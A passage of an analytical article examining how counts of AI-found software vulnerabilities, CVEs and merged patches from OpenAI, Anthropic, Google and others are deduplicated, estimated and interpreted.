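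A developer can check its own findings for repeats before sending them. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme run with Trail of Bits for open-source maintainers, security engineers review findings before they are sent. But a developer can't check for reports that other people have sent privately, so simultaneous discovery is partly outside its control. Simultaneous discovery may be what OpenAI means by "dual reporting" on two of its CVEs.

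### The 948 Linux flaws

OpenAI's total of 948 is meant to exclude repeats. OpenAI started with 1,169 working exploits and removed 221 (about 19%) as repeated variants. Antipov (2026), in *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux*, reports for a Russian news site that the agents searched 5,034 selected sections of code totaling 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the Linux kernel. The agents took 12 hours to flag candidates and 30 hours to reproduce about three-quarters of them. They lacked the time or the right conditions to confirm the rest.

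The total depends on the rule for deciding when two exploits are variants of one flaw. Neither Antipov nor OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), another Russian report, gives that rule or the kernel's version number, although Antipov writes that the agents scanned the code that was current in mid-October. Anyone repeating the count would need both the rule and the version number.

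The rule also affects the 1,724 candidates that the agents reproduced, which Leong and OpenNET both describe as vulnerabilities. If the agents wrote several exploits for some of these candidates, all 1,724 might be distinct. But if some candidates are the same flaw, the 1,724 include repeats too. At the same rate of 19%, about 1,400 would be distinct.

An exploit can also succeed through the wrong flaw. Antipov reports that in one early run, 20 of 200 successful exploits gained root access through a different flaw from the one assigned, so an agent could exploit one flaw twice and get credit for two. OpenAI tightened the procedure after noticing this, but Antipov does not report the error rate after the change. If the rate were still 10%, about 95 of the 948 flaws would have no working exploit of their own, though they could still be real, since the system had reproduced them in an earlier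 step.

According to OpenNET, at least one flaw that an agent found was in QEMU, the emulator that isolated the test environment, rather than in the kernel. OpenNET does not make clear whether OpenAI included it in the 948.

Human reviewers should catch many such errors. OpenNET reports that a person checked every exploit and patch. Antipov says specialists checked the causes, exploits and patches before sending material to the Linux developers, who had received hundreds of reports and fixes by then. So it is not entirely clear whether people have reviewed all 948 or only those they have sent.

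Even if all 948 flaws are distinct, some were not new, since Linux developers fixed some of them independently. Neither Russian report gives how many of the flaws other people already knew about. If Robinson's 30% applied, about 280 would have been known already and roughly 660 would be new, but a single large scan may overlap with other people's work much more or less than an average report does.

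OpenAI's findings could have overlapped with plenty of other work. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* describes a slide by the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman that shows nearly 2,000 vulnerabilities for version 7.2 of the kernel, up from around 500 for version 6.9. OpenAI's total is about half the number for version 7.2, although most of those 2,000 may be less serious.

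The number of flaws that matter to a particular user may be much smaller than 948. Kroah-Hartman told Vaughan-Nichols in May that the privilege escalation flaws then in the news were "very minor", because few systems now have untrusted users. He was discussing other flaws, months before OpenAI's announcement, but the same argument applies to any attack that starts from an ordinary account. Strong defences also help. According to OpenNET, 21 of OpenAI's root exploits worked in the hardened environment that Google uses for its kernelCTF contest, which is still a lot given that contestants there had demonstrated only 26 in all of 2026.

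Outsiders will be able to check the 948 more easily as fixes appear, because they can count the separate repairs and look for flaws that share one, as in the invented program. When the study ended, the kernel had 61 fixes, so outsiders could do this for only about 6% of the total.

### Three models on the same code

Deduplication also lets researchers compare what different models find. In November 2026, Echo, which had earlier compared severity ratings for Anthropic's flaws, published a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. All three models searched the same versions of three open-source projects, with the same harness and validation process. Two were Java libraries and the third was a JavaScript package. Echo has not named the projects because it is still reporting the flaws.

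The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues, according to Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*:

| Found by | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One model only | 100 | 83% |
| Two models | 20 | 17% |
| All three models | 1 | 1% |

Echo removed 73% of the findings, but these were not all duplicates, because it also removed false positives, documented behaviour and flaws that an attacker could not reach. The table shows that 22 of the removed findings must have been repeats between models, since the 121 distinct issues would have produced 143 findings (100 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 1) if each model had reported each of its issues once. Mitchell does not say how many of the other 303 removed findings were repeats by the same model and how many were findings that Echo rejected.

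Mythos had the most findings that passed validation, but GPT-5.6 Sol led on one project, and GLM-5.3 found issues that the other two missed. The search cost $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. Adding the two cheaper models to Mythos therefore added only $52 to the cost of the search, not counting the work of checking their findings.

The models also disagreed about severity. GLM-5.3 rated one issue in the JavaScript package critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol treated the behaviour as documented. Echo rated it low after testing. Overall, the models rated 45% of the findings high or critical, and only 26% kept such a rating after validation.

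Echo concludes that attackers and defenders who use different models may find different flaws, so defenders should not rely on one model. Echo sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it chose the projects and judged the findings itself. The security firm SRLabs got a similar result when it ran four models on two codebases. Their combined findings covered much more than those of any single model.

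### Estimating what all three missed

The overlap between the tools' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws none of them found. This method, called capture-recapture, works like error seeding, except that the flaws one tool finds take the place of planted ones. Suppose tool A finds 40 flaws and tool B finds 30, including 12 of A's. B has found 30% of A's flaws, so it has presumably found about 30% of all the flaws, and the total is about 30/0.3, or 100.

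For three or more samples, they often use an estimator developed by Anne Chao. It needs only the number of issues found exactly once (*f*₁) and exactly twice (*f*₂). To see why, suppose there are *N* issues, and each of three models has the same independent chance *p* of finding each one. The expected numbers are then:

```
found by no model       f0  =  N × (1 − p)³
found by one model      f1  =  N × 3p(1 − p)²
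found by two models     f2  =  N × 3p²(1 − p)
```

Dividing *f*₁² by 3*f*₂ cancels *p* from the top and bottom and leaves exactly *f*₀. With Echo's numbers:

```
f0  =  f1² / (3 × f2)  =  100² / (3 × 20)  =  167
```

Textbooks usually write this as the equivalent (2/3) × *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). Adding the 167 unseen issues to the 121 that the models found gives a total of about 288, so the three models together would have found about 42%.

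On average, each model found about 48 of the estimated 288 issues, or one in six. If every model had an independent one-in-six chance of finding each issue, we would expect 100 issues found by one model, 20 by two and 1.3 by all three. The first two numbers match Echo's because the calculation started from them. Only the third number tests the assumption, and Echo's count was one.

Three runs of a single model would overlap just as little if each run had an independent one-in-six chance of finding each flaw. This possibility weakens Echo's explanation that the small overlap comes from differences between the models. Echo could test that explanation by running one of the models three times.

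### Why 42% is a rough limit

Some flaws are easier to find than others, and models tend to find the same easy ones. This makes the overlap larger than it would be if all flaws were equally hard to find. The formula then underestimates the number of unseen issues, so statisticians treat its result as a lower limit. The 42% is therefore an upper limit on the share found. Flaws that no current model can find have no effect on the data.

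But other problems can raise the true share above 42%:

| Assumption about Echo's data | Valid distinct issues found | Estimated or assumed unseen | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data are right and all issues are equally hard to find | 121 | 167 | 42% |
| 200 further issues are beyond all three models | 121 | 367 | 25% |
| Ten single-model issues are really five issues that two models found | 116 | 108 | 52% |
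| 20 of the single-model issues are false positives | 101 | 107 | 49% |

Failing to match five pairs of reports adds about 60 nonexistent flaws to the estimate of how many remain. False positives are a problem because two models seldom make the same mistake, so most false positives are counted among the issues found only once. Echo removed the false positives it recognised, but it calls the 121 issues "potential". It sent 55 findings rated high or critical to automated proof-of-concept testing, which confirmed 31 at high severity. Some of the other 24 may be real but less severe.

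The models may also have different strengths, which can make the formula overestimate the number of unseen flaws. Suppose three models each specialise in a different type of flaw and find all 40 flaws of that type. Together they have found everything, but their findings don't overlap, so the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite estimate. SRLabs saw some specialisation in its test, in which Claude was good at reasoning about a program's architecture and GLM-5 at following data through the code. Differences in overall skill have a similar but smaller effect. If one model finds 30% of the flaws and the other two find 10% each, the formula overestimates the number of unseen flaws by about 30%.

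Finally, the estimate is imprecise because only 20 issues were found twice. Even if all the assumptions hold, the usual 95% interval runs from about 92 to 302 unseen issues, which means the models found between 29% and 57% of the total. Echo also combined three projects, and a separate estimate for each would be better if the models' success varied between them.

Despite these problems, the estimate makes it unlikely that any of the three models found most of the flaws, unless the models specialise strongly. One in six is far below Aardvark's 92%, though the figures come from different agents, code and budgets.

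Developers could publish similar estimates for their own searches, for example from GPT-6 Cyber's 948 Linux flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol's 166. If both models searched the same code and GPT-6 Cyber's flaws included all 166 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, the estimated total would be 948, so GPT-6 Cyber would have found nearly everything that either model could exploit. If they included only 83, the estimate would be 948 × 166/83, or 1,896, and about half would remain to be found.

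## What a count of CVEs shows

CVE identifiers seem to help with counting because the catalogue is public, each number should stand for one vulnerability, and the company that built the agent does not normally assign the numbers. But the organisations that assign them have very different habits, so the same work by an agent could lead to five CVEs in one project and forty in another. OpenAI reported ten CVEs in October 2025 and fourteen in March 2026, and Anthropic counted 230 in November.

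### How a flaw gets a number

MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs the CVE catalogue with money from the US government. It and hundreds of CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers. Anyone may request one, including the person who found the flaw, the maintainer or a customer. The request should go to the CNA responsible for the software, which is often the software's maker. OpenSSL, for example, assigns the numbers for its encryption library. GitHub assigns them for projects on its site whose maintainers ask it to, Red Hat covers a lot of other open-source software, and MITRE handles requests that no other CNA covers.

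The CNA decides whether the report describes a vulnerability, which the programme's rules define as a weakness that someone could exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. If programmers could fix two problems independently, each should normally get its own number. The CNA can reserve a number while the flaw is still secret. To publish the record, it has to name the affected product and versions, describe the problem and link to a public reference.

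The rules set no minimum severity for a CVE. OpenSSL fixed twelve CVEs in January 2026, and its *Vulnerabilities 3.6* rates ten of them low. One of the ten lets an attacker write, at most, a single zero byte just before the start of a buffer.

The rules don't require a proof of concept either, and a CNA may do very little checking. OpenAI reported a serious flaw in the encryption program GnuPG on 18 January 2026. On 27 January at 16:44 UTC, James (2026), in *GnuPG security release*, passed on the project's advisory to a security mailing list, including a note that the flaw had no CVE yet. At 18:36, MITRE published *CVE-2026-24881* (2026), which cites this message. Somebody had filled in MITRE's request form, and MITRE reserved and published the number within the same second. It probably relied on GnuPG's account without reproducing the flaw. That was reasonable, because GnuPG had just released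 a fix, but it means the real outside check came from GnuPG's developers.

Anyone who disagrees with a record can complain to the CNA, and then to the organisation that supervises it. The CNA can correct the record, mark it as disputed or reject it. A rejected record stays in the catalogue but no longer counts as a vulnerability. A disputed record remains published, so a simple count includes it. For example, CVE-2020-19909 describes a bug in how curl handles very long delays between download attempts. Curl's maintainers objected that it was not a security problem, and the record is now marked as disputed.

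### OpenAI's list, record by record

OpenAI's March 2026 announcement mentions fourteen CVEs in its text but lists sixteen in its appendix. The details below come from the public records for all sixteen. Each severity is the project's own rating where it gave one, and otherwise the CNA's.

| Project | CVEs | Published | CNA | Severity | Finder credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GnuTLS, an encryption library | 3 | July 2025 | Red Hat | One medium, two low | OpenAI for two, David Aitel for one |
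| Thorium, a system for analysing malware | 7 | September 2025 | CISA | All medium | OpenAI |
| GnuPG | 2 | January 2026 | MITRE | Both high | OpenAI |
| Gogs, a service for hosting code | 2 | February 2026 | GitHub | One high, one medium | OpenAI |
| OpenSSL | 2 | January 2026 | OpenSSL | One high, one moderate | Researchers at Aisle and Metadust |

The dates may explain the totals. By October 2025, the catalogue contained the three GnuTLS records and the seven Thorium records, which add up to the ten that OpenAI gave when it launched Aardvark. The GnuPG and Gogs records bring the total to fourteen, the number OpenAI gave in March. The remaining two are the OpenSSL flaws, which OpenSSL credits to other people. So OpenAI probably counted fourteen flaws as its own and added two that others had also reported. If so, outsiders can also trace the ten CVEs from October, although OpenAI never listed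 them.

The seven CVEs from CVE-2025-35430 to CVE-2025-35436 all belong to Thorium. OpenAI's list doesn't name the project in any of those entries, so a reader could easily miss this. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, makes Thorium and was also the CNA, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-35430*. Thorium therefore accounts for half of the fourteen CVEs and seven of the ten from October.

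CISA (2025) scores the seven flaws between 4.2 and 5.4 out of 10. One let an attacker send unlimited verification emails to a user who had not confirmed their account. Another let someone keep using an old login token after the user had changed the password. CISA's advisory marks three of the seven as having a public proof of concept. The flaws are real, and CISA fixed all of them, but seven medium-severity flaws in one program are weak evidence that an agent can find serious flaws in many kinds of code.

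OpenAI wrote that it had reported "critical vulnerabilities" to projects including GnuTLS, Gogs and Thorium. None of the sixteen flaws in the table is rated critical. Four are rated high, ten medium or moderate, and two low. Other raters scored some of the flaws higher. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25242* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 9.8 (critical) for one of the Gogs flaws under the older version of the scoring system, next to GitHub's 6.9 (medium) under the newer one. The flaw lets anyone upload files to a Gogs server with the default settings. The GnuTLS project rated one of its flaws medium, and OpenAI's own report of that flaw, OpenAI's *[Security] Vulnerability in GnuTLS SCT extension parsing*, also described it as a medium risk.

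### Who found the flaws

A CVE record has a field for credits, but the CNA can leave it empty. The official records for the GnuPG and Gogs flaws name no finder. The evidence that OpenAI found them is in other documents, such as GnuPG's advisory and the GitHub security advisory *Unauthenticated File Upload in Gogs* (2026), which names OpenAI Security Research as the discoverer. A search of only the CVE credits would miss these four flaws, so an outsider's count can easily be too low.

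The GnuTLS credits are less clear. Coopersmith (2025), in *gnutls 3.8.10 fixes 4 CVEs*, quotes the project's release notes, which credit OpenAI with reporting two of the three flaws on its list and David Aitel with the third. They give no affiliation for Aitel. The three reports have consecutive CVE and GnuTLS issue tracker numbers, so they probably arrived together from the same team.

The release notes also state that OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, had "spotted" one of OpenAI's two. An ordinary fuzzer therefore shares the credit for a flaw on a list of "high impact OSS vulnerabilities discovered by Codex Security". OpenAI may have meant this by dual reporting, but that would make the totals of ten and fourteen harder to explain.

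OpenSSL credits the more serious of its two flaws, CVE-2025-15467, to Stanislav Fort of Aisle, a startup with its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities. Fort reported it on 14 December 2025, according to a notice archived by Openwall (2026). OpenSSL credits the other, CVE-2025-11187, to two people from Aisle and one from a company called Metadust. AISLE's *OpenSSL Stack Overflow* claims that the startup's system found all twelve vulnerabilities in that release. OpenSSL's records support this, because they credit at least one Aisle researcher with each.

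OpenAI may well have found the two OpenSSL flaws independently. A project normally credits whoever reported a flaw first, and someone who reports it a week later may get no mention. But an outsider can't distinguish someone who reported a flaw late from someone who never found it. The public documents directly link thirteen of the sixteen CVEs to OpenAI and support a reasonable inference that Aitel's is also OpenAI's. The only public evidence that OpenAI found the two in OpenSSL is its own claim.

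The records also don't show how much of the work the agent did, because they credit OpenAI Security Research, a team of people. Red Hat learned of the certtool flaw in GnuTLS on 15 April 2025, according to *CVE-2025-32990* (2025) from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security centre. That was six months before OpenAI launched Aardvark, though OpenAI may have been using an early version by then. But a CVE looks the same whether an agent found the flaw unaided or a researcher found it with some help from an agent.

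### One flaw with several numbers, and the reverse

OpenAI's sixteen CVE identifiers fill fifteen lines because one line covers two problems in the part of Thorium that sends verification emails. CISA gave them separate numbers because one is a missing limit on emails and the other is a crash that a specially written address can cause. CISA links the seven Thorium CVEs to four commits, since one commit fixed three of the flaws and another fixed two. Thorium therefore adds six to a total that counts OpenAI's lines, seven to one that counts CVEs and four to one that counts commits. Seven is probably the best count of the flaws, because the problems have little to do with each other.

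Anthropic's dashboard has more examples. On 2 November 2026, it listed 95 of the 230 CVEs publicly, and these belonged to 91 findings, because four findings had two CVEs each:

| Finding | Project | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9 | FreeBSD, an operating system | CVE-2026-5398 and CVE-2026-6386 |
| ANT-2026-PJV7Z0AR | open62541, a library for industrial machines | CVE-2026-63559 and CVE-2026-65423 |
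| ANT-2026-JS5D1Z2X | wolfSSL, an encryption library | CVE-2026-5295 and CVE-2026-6678 |
| ANT-2026-RXYVE4DZ | FreeRDP, a remote desktop program | CVE-2026-40033 and CVE-2026-44421 |

The title of the FreeBSD finding describes an attack that combines two mistakes in different parts of the system, so two CVEs are correct and Anthropic's count of one finding is arguably too low. The open62541 finding looks like a single integer overflow, and the dashboard has no explanation for its second CVE.

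GHSAs complicate the count further. Three of the FreeRDP findings have four CVEs between them and three GHSAs that the dashboard links to all three findings, so they add seven to Anthropic's total of 733 identifiers. If every finding with a CVE also had one GHSA, and none had more, the 733 identifiers would represent 503 findings. If no finding had both, they would represent 733. The true number is probably between these, though cases like FreeRDP could make it slightly lower.

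A valid report can also leave the CVE count unchanged. In February 2026, Jan Lübbe of the company Pengutronix told OpenSSL that the flaw Fort had reported also affected a second type of message. OpenSSL expanded the existing CVE record instead of issuing a new one. Anthropic notes that some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and it leaves that decision to them.

Paperwork probably influences many of these decisions. For each of radare2's 372 reports from OSS Scanner, its maintainer, pancake, has to reproduce the bug, assess its impact, find the commits that introduced it, check whether the fix covers related cases and write everything up. Pancake says this was too much for one person without better tools, so the maintainer wrote a program to register advisories and request CVEs. The same 372 reports could lead to hundreds of CVEs or none, depending on whether a hobbyist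 makes time for the paperwork.

### Firefox and the Linux kernel

A count of CVEs in Firefox can be far below the number of flaws fixed. Pancake writes that version 150, released on 21 April 2026, contained 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos had found. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has long grouped memory errors that its own developers find, so one CVE can cover all such errors fixed in a release. As an invented example, if Mozilla gave 20 of the 271 flaws their own CVEs and put the other 251 into three groups, the CVE count would be 23.

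The count is even lower on Anthropic's public list, where the only CVE for Mozilla's code is the one for the NSS flaw. The list covers flaws that Anthropic disclosed through its own programme and whose disclosure window has closed, so it may leave out flaws that Mozilla found by running the model itself. Someone comparing Firefox 150 with another product should therefore compare the number of fixes in each, and check how many errors are covered by any CVE that describes a group of memory errors.

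The Linux kernel's developers go to the other extreme. They have been their own CNA since February 2024, and their documentation describes a deliberately cautious policy. When a fix reaches a stable version, they assign a CVE if the bug might affect security, without first establishing that anyone could exploit it. They argue that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, because everything else on the computer depends on the kernel, and that it is often unclear whether a bug is exploitable when they fix it.

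This policy helps explain why a chart by Greg Kroah-Hartman shows, according to Linux Magazine, nearly 2,000 vulnerabilities for version 7.2. A new version appears every nine or ten weeks, so that would be about 30 CVEs a day. TechSpot (2026) gives a more cautious figure for the same chart, more than 1,500, and reports that the vast majority are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers and features. The kernel's developers have removed some of those old drivers, along with the flawed code behind dozens of CVEs.

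But the policy doesn't explain the increase, because it was already in force for version 6.9, when the count was about 500. If the developers have applied it the same way since, they must now be fixing three or four times as many bugs of this kind. TechSpot attributes most of the recent discoveries to AI tools. The kernel's CVEs are therefore reasonable evidence that these tools have found a lot of bugs, but poor evidence of how many of those bugs an attacker could use.

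Curl's team accepted only five of OSS Scanner's 45 reports as vulnerabilities, but another 36 described real bugs. Under the kernel's policy, as many as 41 of the reports could have received CVEs.

A developer can therefore raise its count just by choosing a different target. If the kernel's developers merge fixes for most of OpenAI's 948 flaws, OpenAI's total could rise from fourteen to several hundred. Some of the increase would reflect a better agent, since OpenAI reported a working exploit for each flaw, but much of it would come from searching a huge program whose developers assign CVE numbers freely.

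### More CVEs at 21 organisations

Comparing counts for the same projects over time avoids some of these problems, because each project's habits may stay roughly constant. Epoch AI counted high and critical CVEs at 21 notable organisations to see whether Mythos Preview had made a difference. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its partners access to the model, and 262% above the baseline in May. Epoch AI expected the numbers to grow further, because a flaw often enters the public record some time after its discovery.

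The CVE count doesn't show that Mythos Preview finds 3.6 times as many flaws as earlier tools, because spending on the search rose sharply at the same time, as Epoch AI points out. Project Glasswing alone offered up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

The number of flaws found is the amount spent multiplied by the number of flaws found per dollar. The CVE series shows only the product, which many combinations could explain:

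| Spending in May, compared with 2025 | Flaws found per dollar, compared with 2025 |
|---|---|
| The same | 3.6 times as many |
| Twice as much | 1.8 times as many |
| 3.6 times as much | The same |
| Ten times as much | About a third as many |

Even the last row does not rule out a better model. Searchers usually find the easiest flaws first, so with any tool, spending ten times as much would probably yield fewer than ten times as many flaws. The table's comparison also holds only if the organisations published the same share of their flaws as before. If they began to publish flaws they would previously have fixed quietly, the count would rise even if the search had not improved.

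Other evidence suggests that earlier systems were already good at finding vulnerabilities. Months before Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its partners, AISLE's researchers reported the flaws they had found in OpenSSL, a library that many people had tested for decades. AISLE says one of the flaws dated from 1998. Epoch AI also cites Mythos Preview's modest results on curl, which other AI tools had already searched.

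To separate the model's effect from the effect of spending, someone would have to run an older model and Mythos Preview on the same version of the code with equal budgets. A weaker but cheaper check would be to compare the 21 organisations with similar ones that had no access to Mythos Preview. If CVEs rose nearly as much at those organisations, the new model could explain only a small part of the increase.

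### From a count to a rate

Each of OpenAI's fourteen CVEs shows that an organisation other than OpenAI accepted that the flaw existed, and anyone can look up the affected versions and usually the fix. Readers can't learn this much about the 792 critical findings that Codex Security made in private code. They should still check which CNA assigned a number, because some security companies are CNAs for flaws that their own researchers find. None of the sixteen on OpenAI's list was assigned that way.

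But fourteen CVEs are compatible with almost any level of precision. If OpenAI sent maintainers 20 reports, at least 70% of them described a vulnerability that a CNA accepted. If it sent 1,400, the confirmed share is 1%. The announcement doesn't give the number of reports, or the cost, which a buyer would need to work out a price per flaw. The list also contains no information about recall.

Dividing CVEs by reports can also mislead, even when a developer publishes both numbers. Anthropic's 230 CVEs are 4.5% of the 5,087 flaws it has reported, but the other 95.5% were not necessarily wrong. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers work at very different speeds. GnuPG released a fix nine days after OpenAI's report. OpenAI's report on unauthenticated uploads in Gogs is dated 5 August 2025, and GitHub published the CVE 198 days later, on 19 February 2026.

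A developer could calculate a fairer rate by taking every report it sent in one month, waiting a year, and publishing how many had led to a CVE, how many the maintainers had fixed without one, how many they had rejected and how many were still unanswered. The combined share of the first two groups would approximate precision and would not depend on whether the reports went to curl or the Linux kernel.

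## What a count of merged patches shows

A CVE records that a flaw exists, but users are no safer until somebody fixes it. Developers therefore also publish counts of fixes.

When a maintainer merges a patch, it shows that the maintainer judged the change worth having. It does not show that the change was the right repair. Here are three invented patches for the NSS flaw, in which 23 extensions go into a list with room for 22:

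```c
#define MAX_EXTENSIONS 23                         /* patch A */

if (count >= MAX_EXTENSIONS) return ERROR;        /* patch B */

#define MAX_EXTENSIONS NUMBER_OF_KNOWN_EXTENSIONS /* patch C */
```

Patch A works until somebody adds a 24th extension. Patch B permanently prevents the overflow but makes connections that use all 23 extensions fail. Patch C ties the limit to the number of extensions that exist, so the two can't become mismatched again. A maintainer might merge any of them, and each would count as one fix.

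A merged patch doesn't show whether an attacker could have used the flaw, since maintainers fix harmless bugs too, or whether the agent wrote the patch unaided. The patch protects only people who install a version that includes it. If the flaw is in a library, users may have to wait for every program that carries its own copy to update it.

### CodeMender's 72 fixes

*Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) reports that Google's CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, including some projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. The fixes must be in public repositories, but the announcement doesn't list them, so outsiders can't easily trace the total. It also doesn't say how many patches Google submitted, so readers can't calculate the acceptance rate, which would be 90% for 80 submissions and 24% for 300.

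CodeMender does two kinds of work. It repairs specific flaws, and it hardens code so that whole classes of flaw become harder to exploit. For example, Google used it to add annotations to parts of libwebp, an image library, that give the compiler the length of each list. Much simplified, the change looks like this:

```c
void fill(int *table, int size);                     /* before */
void fill(int *__counted_by(size) table, int size);  /* after  */
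```

The compiler can then add checks that stop the program before it writes outside the table. Popa and Flynn write that such annotations would have made a 2023 libwebp flaw, which attackers used against iPhones, impossible to exploit. One hardening change may therefore be worth more than several repairs, but it doesn't necessarily fix an actual vulnerability. The announcement doesn't break down the 72 patches, so they could be 72 repaired vulnerabilities or a few repairs and a lot of hardening.

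The count also doesn't measure how well CodeMender finds flaws. Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz in July 2026, as Kilian and Ingram (2026) explain in *From Finding to Fixing*. The fuzzer finds a memory error in a C or C++ program and CodeMender writes the repair, so a merged patch is evidence only of skill at repair.

Google also filters the patches before maintainers see them. The system checks that each one compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's tests, and then Google's engineers review it. In 2025, researchers also reviewed all of CodeMender's patches. Google sends no patches to projects that restrict code written by AI, so those projects' policies affect the count as well. Google does not seem to have published a newer total than the 72.

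### Codex Security's half a million

OpenAI's figures are thousands of times larger. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 Codex Security findings as fixed, and that over 500,000 had "automatically been determined to be fixed". A graphic in the same announcement shortens the second figure to "500K+ Fixed findings", without the word "automatically".

Neither figure is a count of merged patches. Codex Security proposes a patch and the customer decides what to do with it, according to OpenAI's *FAQ*. The customer may merge it, write a different one or delete the code.

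OpenAI does not seem to have explained how its software decides that a finding is fixed, either in the FAQ or in the newer help page, *Codex Security*. The best clue comes from a related command-line tool, whose documentation appears in Socket's *@openai/codex-security*. The tool can compare two scans of the same code, matching findings by root cause and labeling each one new, persisting, reopened, resolved or unknown. It does not treat a finding missing from the later scan as resolved if that scan was incomplete or did not cover the same code.

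These are sensible precautions, but they suggest that a finding can count as resolved simply because a complete scan no longer reports it. If the cloud service behind the 500,000 works in a similar way, several different events could add to the total:

| Why the finding disappeared | Is the flaw gone? |
|---|---|
| Somebody repaired it | Yes |
| Somebody deleted the code for another reason | Yes, but without a security fix |
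| The agent missed the flaw the second time | No |
| The agent was wrong the first time and changed its mind | There was no flaw |

The third row could matter a lot. Suppose an agent reports 1,000 real flaws, nobody repairs any of them, and a second scan has an 80% chance of finding each one again. The second report will miss about 200 of them, and software that treats a missing flaw as repaired would count all 200 as fixed. A third scan would find about 160 of those again, so a careful count would exclude findings that reopen. OpenAI did not say whether it had done this.

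The 500,000 fixes may also include some made before the agent existed. When Codex Security first goes through a project's history, it could flag a commit from 2019 whose flaw somebody repaired in 2021, and OpenAI may count that repair.

Many of the 500,000 fixed findings were probably not serious. Codex Security's beta produced about one critical or high-severity finding per 106 commits. Unless that rate later rose sharply, the 30 million commits scanned by June would have produced only about 284,000 such findings, fixed or not.

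The 70,000 findings that people marked are better evidence because a person made a decision about each one, though some people may have just been clearing a list. OpenAI did not say whether these overlap with the findings that the software considered fixed. Even if they all do, people had marked only about one in seven of the software's findings as fixed.

Rerunning the proof of concept would be a stronger automatic test. OpenAI recommends this in its instructions for fixing a finding with Codex, which end by telling the agent to verify that the issue no longer reproduces. OpenAI's *Defense Factory Playbook* goes further and suggests that customers measure "verified remediation", meaning whether deployed fixes close exposures faster without breaking services. OpenAI could publish how many of its 500,000 findings meet either standard.

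### Anthropic's 629 patches

Anthropic's count concerns public code and comes with a denominator, the number of flaws it has reported to maintainers. The totals for May come from Anthropic's dashboard as it stood then:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

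The outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, and curl's team found real defects behind 91% of the unreviewed reports it received, so the 12% can't mean that the other seven in eight reports were wrong.

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: many reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers had too much to do. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The later figures support the third reason. Maintainers patched about three flaws a day between May and the start of September, when the dashboard showed 421, and continued at about the same rate until November. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458 flaws.

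Anthropic also wrote that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the 75 that had been patched, out of 530 such bugs reported at the time. The other 455 were still unpatched, so the eventual average will be longer.

The patch rate also depends heavily on severity. Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws by May, but only 22 of the other 1,066, or 2%. Anthropic could therefore raise its patch rate by reporting fewer minor flaws, even if its findings were no more accurate.

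The number of merged patches also depends on who owns the code. Companies used Claude Security, a tool for scanning their own software, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. That is over 20 times the number of open-source patches on the dashboard in May. Anthropic says most of the difference is because companies can fix their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

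A little paid time can let a maintainer fix many flaws. After OSS Scanner sent 372 reports to radare2, the employer of its maintainer, pancake, set aside two weeks for the work. With the help of other AI tools, pancake fixed about 200 of the flaws in four days, equal to about a third of all the patches on Anthropic's dashboard.

The count can also make Anthropic's findings look better than they are. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched if a patch landed after it sent the report. The report may not have led to the patch, because someone else may have reported the same flaw. The flaw also counts even if the maintainer doesn't agree that it was a vulnerability.

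Anthropic relies on Claude to search for unannounced fixes. Claude could miss a fix or mistake a nearby change for one. Anthropic's procedure for such errors keeps a wrong patch date visible in the ledger as a correction.

Outsiders can check only part of the total. The ledger accounted for 48% of the patches when Garrity checked it around the start of September, and for only about a third by November. Some of the gap may be deliberate, since Anthropic usually keeps the details of a flaw secret for about 45 days after the patch to give users time to install it.

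### Patches that stop only one attack

The usual test of a machine-written patch is to run the proof of concept again. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how often a patch passes this test but fails a stricter one. They collected 112 real bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, and gave an agent the code and a description of each bug. They then ran the proof of concept ten times on each patched program, followed by the project's existing tests and finally the tests that the project's developers had added when they fixed the bug.

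| Model | Stops the proof of concept | Passes the existing tests | Passes the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

With Opus 4.7, 101 patches stopped the proof of concept, but 33 (33%, interval 24% to 42%) failed the developers' new tests. The existing tests barely distinguished good patches from bad ones, because nearly every patch passed them.

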